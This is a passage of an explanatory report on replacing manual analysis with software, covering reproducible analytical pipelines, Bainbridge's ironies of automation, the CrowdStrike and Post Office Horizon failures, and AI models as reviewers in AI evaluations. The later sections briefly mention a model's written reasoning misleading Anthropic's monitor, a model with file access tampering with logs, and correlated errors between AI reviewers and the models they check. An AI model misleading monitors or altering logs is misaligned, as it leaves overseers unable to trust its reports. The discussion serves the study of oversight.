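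Everyone in the sequence could still share a false belief, such as that the 40 tasks resemble real company networks. The engineer, the reviewers and the person who recalculates the figure all take the tasks as given, so their signatures are not evidence that the tasks are realistic. Testing the belief would take someone who has broken into real networks and had no part in writing the tasks.

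## Replacing manual steps with software

Some of the checks in that sequence follow fixed rules, such as counting the transcripts and recalculating the published figure. A program can apply these rules every time, even when people are rushing to meet a deadline. Software can also remove the step that made a check necessary. If a script calculates the 33% and puts it into the system card, nobody has to copy the number by hand and risk getting it wrong.

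### How a reproducible pipeline works

British government statisticians have been replacing manual steps with software since 2017. Their method, the reproducible analytical pipeline, is a set of programs that carries data from its source to a published report with as little manual work as possible. *Benefits to government from Reproducible Analytical Pipelines* (Adaun, Gregory and Upson, 2017) describes the older process, in which figures often passed through statistical software, a spreadsheet, a word processor and a PDF. The pipeline replaces these steps with a single file that mixes text and code.

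Version control software, usually Git, saves each version of the code along with who changed it, when and why. Git doesn't automatically save versions of the data. The UK government Analysis Function's *Reproducible Analytical Pipelines (RAP) strategy* (2022) reports that analysts can't reproduce earlier work if nobody has kept versions of the source data.

A typed data format fixes each column as text, numbers or dates, so the gene name *SEPT2* stays as text. Many pipelines use CSV files, which don't record types, so Excel can still convert the name to a date when someone opens the file. A typed format also accepts a date that is valid but wrong, like the Norwegian fund's.

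Automated tests run every time the pipeline runs. *Reproducible Analytical Pipelines* (2021), a review by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, points out that such a test can stop the process as soon as something unexpected appears. For example, a row-count check in England's transfer of COVID-19 cases could have stopped it at the first oversized file. Someone in a hurry can still disable a test, but version control will record the change.

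A scripted report calculates each figure from the data as it produces the document. This would have prevented Reinhart and Rogoff's copying error, but not their faulty formula. Programmers make mistakes too, and the government's minimum standard requires a colleague to review the code.

### Time saved and errors not counted

The reported time savings are large. At the Office for National Statistics (ONS), a set of crime tables used to take thirteen analysts three weeks. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Using Reproducible Analytical Pipelines (RAP) to improve statistics*, one analyst can now produce them in under an hour. In Scotland, three analysts spent three weeks twice a year preparing information about schools, mostly by copying figures between Excel files. Byers (2023), in *Reproducible Analytical Pipelines*, reports that a pipeline cut this work from 90 working days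 to two.

These examples come from people who built or promoted pipelines, and people are less likely to write blog posts about pipelines they abandoned. The savings also exclude the work of building the pipelines, which took staff on the crime tables two days a week. Adaun and colleagues did estimate the cost, at about £2,500 per publication in the first year, against savings of £8,800 a year afterwards. They then multiplied the savings by about 17,000 publications to reach £149 million, a large extrapolation from the four publications they had studied.

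The evidence on errors is much thinner. Byers calls the new Scottish process less error prone, and the Office for Statistics Regulation credits pipelines with reducing the risk of manual errors, but neither gives error counts from before and after the change. Automating a step that people did by hand removes their copying errors, but the net effect is still uncertain because rewriting an old process as code can expose hidden errors and introduce new ones. A statistics office could measure the net effect by comparing how often it corrects publications before and after automation, using similar publications still made by hand as a control.

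Pipelines also don't correct bad input. The ONS corrected major errors in its retail sales figures in September 2025 and its public finance figures in October. It has not said whether manual work or code caused them, but it names the quality of source data as a problem across its work. Adoption has also been slow. In 2021, the regulator found no organisation that used pipelines by default. Tierney writes in *Darren Tierney reflects on a year at ONS* that "complex manual processes" still slow improvements at the ONS.

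### What an evaluation framework records

Similar tools exist for AI evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, free software for testing AI models, automatically writes a log of each test that includes the model, task, dataset, token and time limits, and software package versions. According to the institute's technical reference, *inspect_ai.log*, the log can also record which version of the evaluation code was used and whether it had changes that weren't saved to version control.

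When a reviewer corrects a score, Inspect keeps the old value, can record who made the change and why, and recalculates the overall result. A separate command turns a log into a settings file for rerunning the same test, so nobody has to re-enter the settings from memory.

People still have to interpret the log. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* guide tells users to check that a run finished successfully before analysing it. By default, Inspect stops at the first task that ends in an error, but an offline target like the six in the earlier example may not count as an error. The model's commands time out, the run ends, and the log may show an ordinary failure.

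The log also records the network settings someone chose, but it doesn't prove that they worked. A log can be tampered with, too, since the guide warns that whoever wrote it "controls every field in it". The edit history therefore protects better against forgetfulness than against a dishonest person or a model that can access the files.

### The work that automation leaves behind

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued, from industrial plants and aircraft, that automating a process can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators. The operators then get little practice, so their skills and knowledge fade. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and they need more skill than in normal operation.

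People who have to take over suddenly also start with little idea of what the system has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for that.

Watching the system doesn't keep people ready. Even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to manage, so Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

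The argument rests on reasoning and a handful of studies of quite different work. An analyst whose script breaks usually has hours rather than seconds to fix it. But the loss of practice probably affects analysts too, because a table that thirteen people once worked on may soon have only one person who understands it. The statistician leading the Scottish project moved to another team near its end. Byers therefore recommends involving more people, though the clearer documentation made it easier for the replacement to take over.

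Bainbridge's remedies include having operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift or practise on a simulator. The systems that fail least may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience with failures.

### One error on millions of machines

Automated distribution can put a mistake on every machine, while a technician who misses a server, as at Knight Capital, makes it on only one. The Hacker News (2024) reported that an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows devices on 19 July 2024.

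CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how automated tests that used manually selected data missed a software error. The company's software looks for signs of attack using rules that arrive in frequent updates. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a kind of rule with 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because the 21st field of every rule contained a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the software never looked for the missing value. The tests missed the mismatch because their data also had a wildcard in that field every time.

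One of the July rules required a particular value in the 21st field. The program that checked new rules also assumed 21 values, so it passed the rule. On customers' computers, the software tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed.

In its first account of the incident, CrowdStrike listed trust in the checking program and the success of earlier updates among its reasons for releasing the update. None of those earlier updates had used the 21st field, so their success provided no evidence about it.

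The company now releases such updates to successively larger groups of machines and waits for results from each group before updating the next. If the first group contains 1% of ten million machines, a bad update crashes 100,000 of them instead of all ten million. This works well for crashes, which are hard to miss. It would do little about a silent failure, such as the default setting that limited some of Anthropic's evaluations to 200,000 tokens, because every group would appear to be fine.

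### When people believe the record

The Post Office Horizon scandal shows how much damage a silent failure can do when people trust the software. From 1999, the UK's Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. If the system showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. By 2015, prosecutors had brought cases against more than 900 sub-postmasters, based largely on Horizon's figures.

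Many of the sub-postmasters said the figures were wrong. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the sub-postmasters lacked access to the internal error records that might have provided that evidence. In December 2019, the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmasters' knowledge. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024.

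One Horizon bug affected a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. The screen froze while a sub-postmistress was recording a delivery of cash, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the delivery again. This produced a false shortfall of £24,000. Comparing Horizon's record with the cash actually sent would have exposed the error, but rereading the record would not.

Staff at an AI developer can make the same mistake about evidence. If an engineer insists that a test was connected to the internet but the log shows that it wasn't, someone has to check the network itself, because rereading the log won't settle the matter.

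### AI models as reviewers and operators

AI models remove one of the difficulties Bainbridge described, because their attention doesn't fade after half an hour. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's search for intrusions. At ten minutes per transcript, the same review would have taken people about 1.5 million hours.

The AI models' measured error rates are fairly low. The strongest AI judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were wrong about 7% to 9% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol missed 11.1% of the faults in real workbooks. People miss about 40% of spreadsheet errors, but the tasks differ too much to compare these rates directly. None of these figures measures how well AI models review code for safety work, although Anthropic lists AI-assisted code review among its safeguards.

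An AI reviewer is less useful when it makes the same errors as the model it is checking. Suppose each gets a share *e* of judgements wrong, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*. The share that both get wrong is:

*e*² + *ρ* × *e* × (1 − *e*)

If a model and its reviewer are each wrong on 80 of 1,000 judgements and their errors are independent, about 6 errors get past the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.42 between the errors of strong models from different companies. At that level, about 37 errors get through, so the reviewer catches only 54% of them, slightly worse than the average human spreadsheet inspector. If a person then caught 60% of those 37, independently of the models, about 15 would be left. That estimate is optimistic, because people and models may well miss some of the same errors too.

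A model's explanations can also mislead a reviewer, as Mythos 5's written reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor, so reviewers sometimes do better when they see less of the model's explanation.

A model that does the work instead of reviewing it can be careless in ways a reviewer won't see. Redwood Research expects AI workers to miss process errors such as exposed reasoning, though this is a judgement, not a measurement. In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as highly capable but not fully reliable at tasks that would take a specialist hours or days. The company was already using the model in training, security and safeguards, but did not let it manage access controls, a limit that holds even when the model is careless.

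An ordinary program is better than an AI reviewer for checking a rule that someone can state exactly. OpenAI's automated scan looked for graders that could see a model's reasoning, a task that suits a program because a grader either receives the reasoning or doesn't.

People and software can also share the work of a review. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic scored its training environments for signs that they might reward seeking power. People then read the highest-scoring ones and found nothing concerning. This saves reviewers time, but it misses any environment that wrongly received a low score. Reading a few low-scoring environments as well would test the scoring.

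### What to keep doing by hand

Automation is a poor fit for work whose methods are still changing. Someone studying the first ten examples of a strange behaviour doesn't yet know which details matter. In a spreadsheet, they can add a column, regroup the cases and see the result at once. A pipeline would need new code for each change, and the Analysis Function reports that frequent changes to the format of input data make pipelines hard to write.

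Adaun and colleagues thought that one-off publications might not justify the effort of learning to code and building a pipeline. The Office for Statistics Regulation replies that even a single analysis benefits from version control and a colleague's review. Both can be right, since saving versions takes much less work than automating the whole job. In *RAP for general analysis*, the Department for Education sensibly asks analysts to apply further practices where useful and proportionate. A spreadsheet that began as an experiment becomes risky when people keep using it for regular decisions.

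People can also notice problems that no rule describes. For example, someone at Anthropic opened the agents' shared notebook because progress seemed slow. More broadly, *The ironies of human factors* (2025) calls the variability of human performance "an indispensable asset" and argues that few procedures or automated systems would work without it. That variability also causes slips and omissions, so it is most valuable where nobody can write a complete procedure.

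| Feature of the task | Who should do it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same steps recur on the same kind of data | Software | Calculating a success rate from run records |
| Someone can state the rule completely | Software | Checking that every run has a transcript |
| The task is new or keeps changing | A person, who saves each version | Sorting the first cases of an unfamiliar behaviour |
| The answer depends on values or disputed judgement | People | Deciding whether a risk is acceptable |
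| Faults are rare, and recognising them takes context | Both: software searches, people judge | Looking for intrusions in millions of transcripts |
| One mistake would affect many systems | Both: software installs in stages, a person can stop it | Changing the default settings for every evaluation |

Even when software handles most of a task, doing a small share by hand keeps people in practice and tests the software. A team could score 20 random transcripts a month by hand before looking at the automated grader's verdicts, which would take a little over three hours at ten minutes each. If the grader is wrong on 10% of transcripts and the person is always right, the chance of at least one disagreement is 88%. At an error rate of 1%, the chance falls to 18%, so the team would have to combine several months of results to find out how often the grader makes rarer mistakes.
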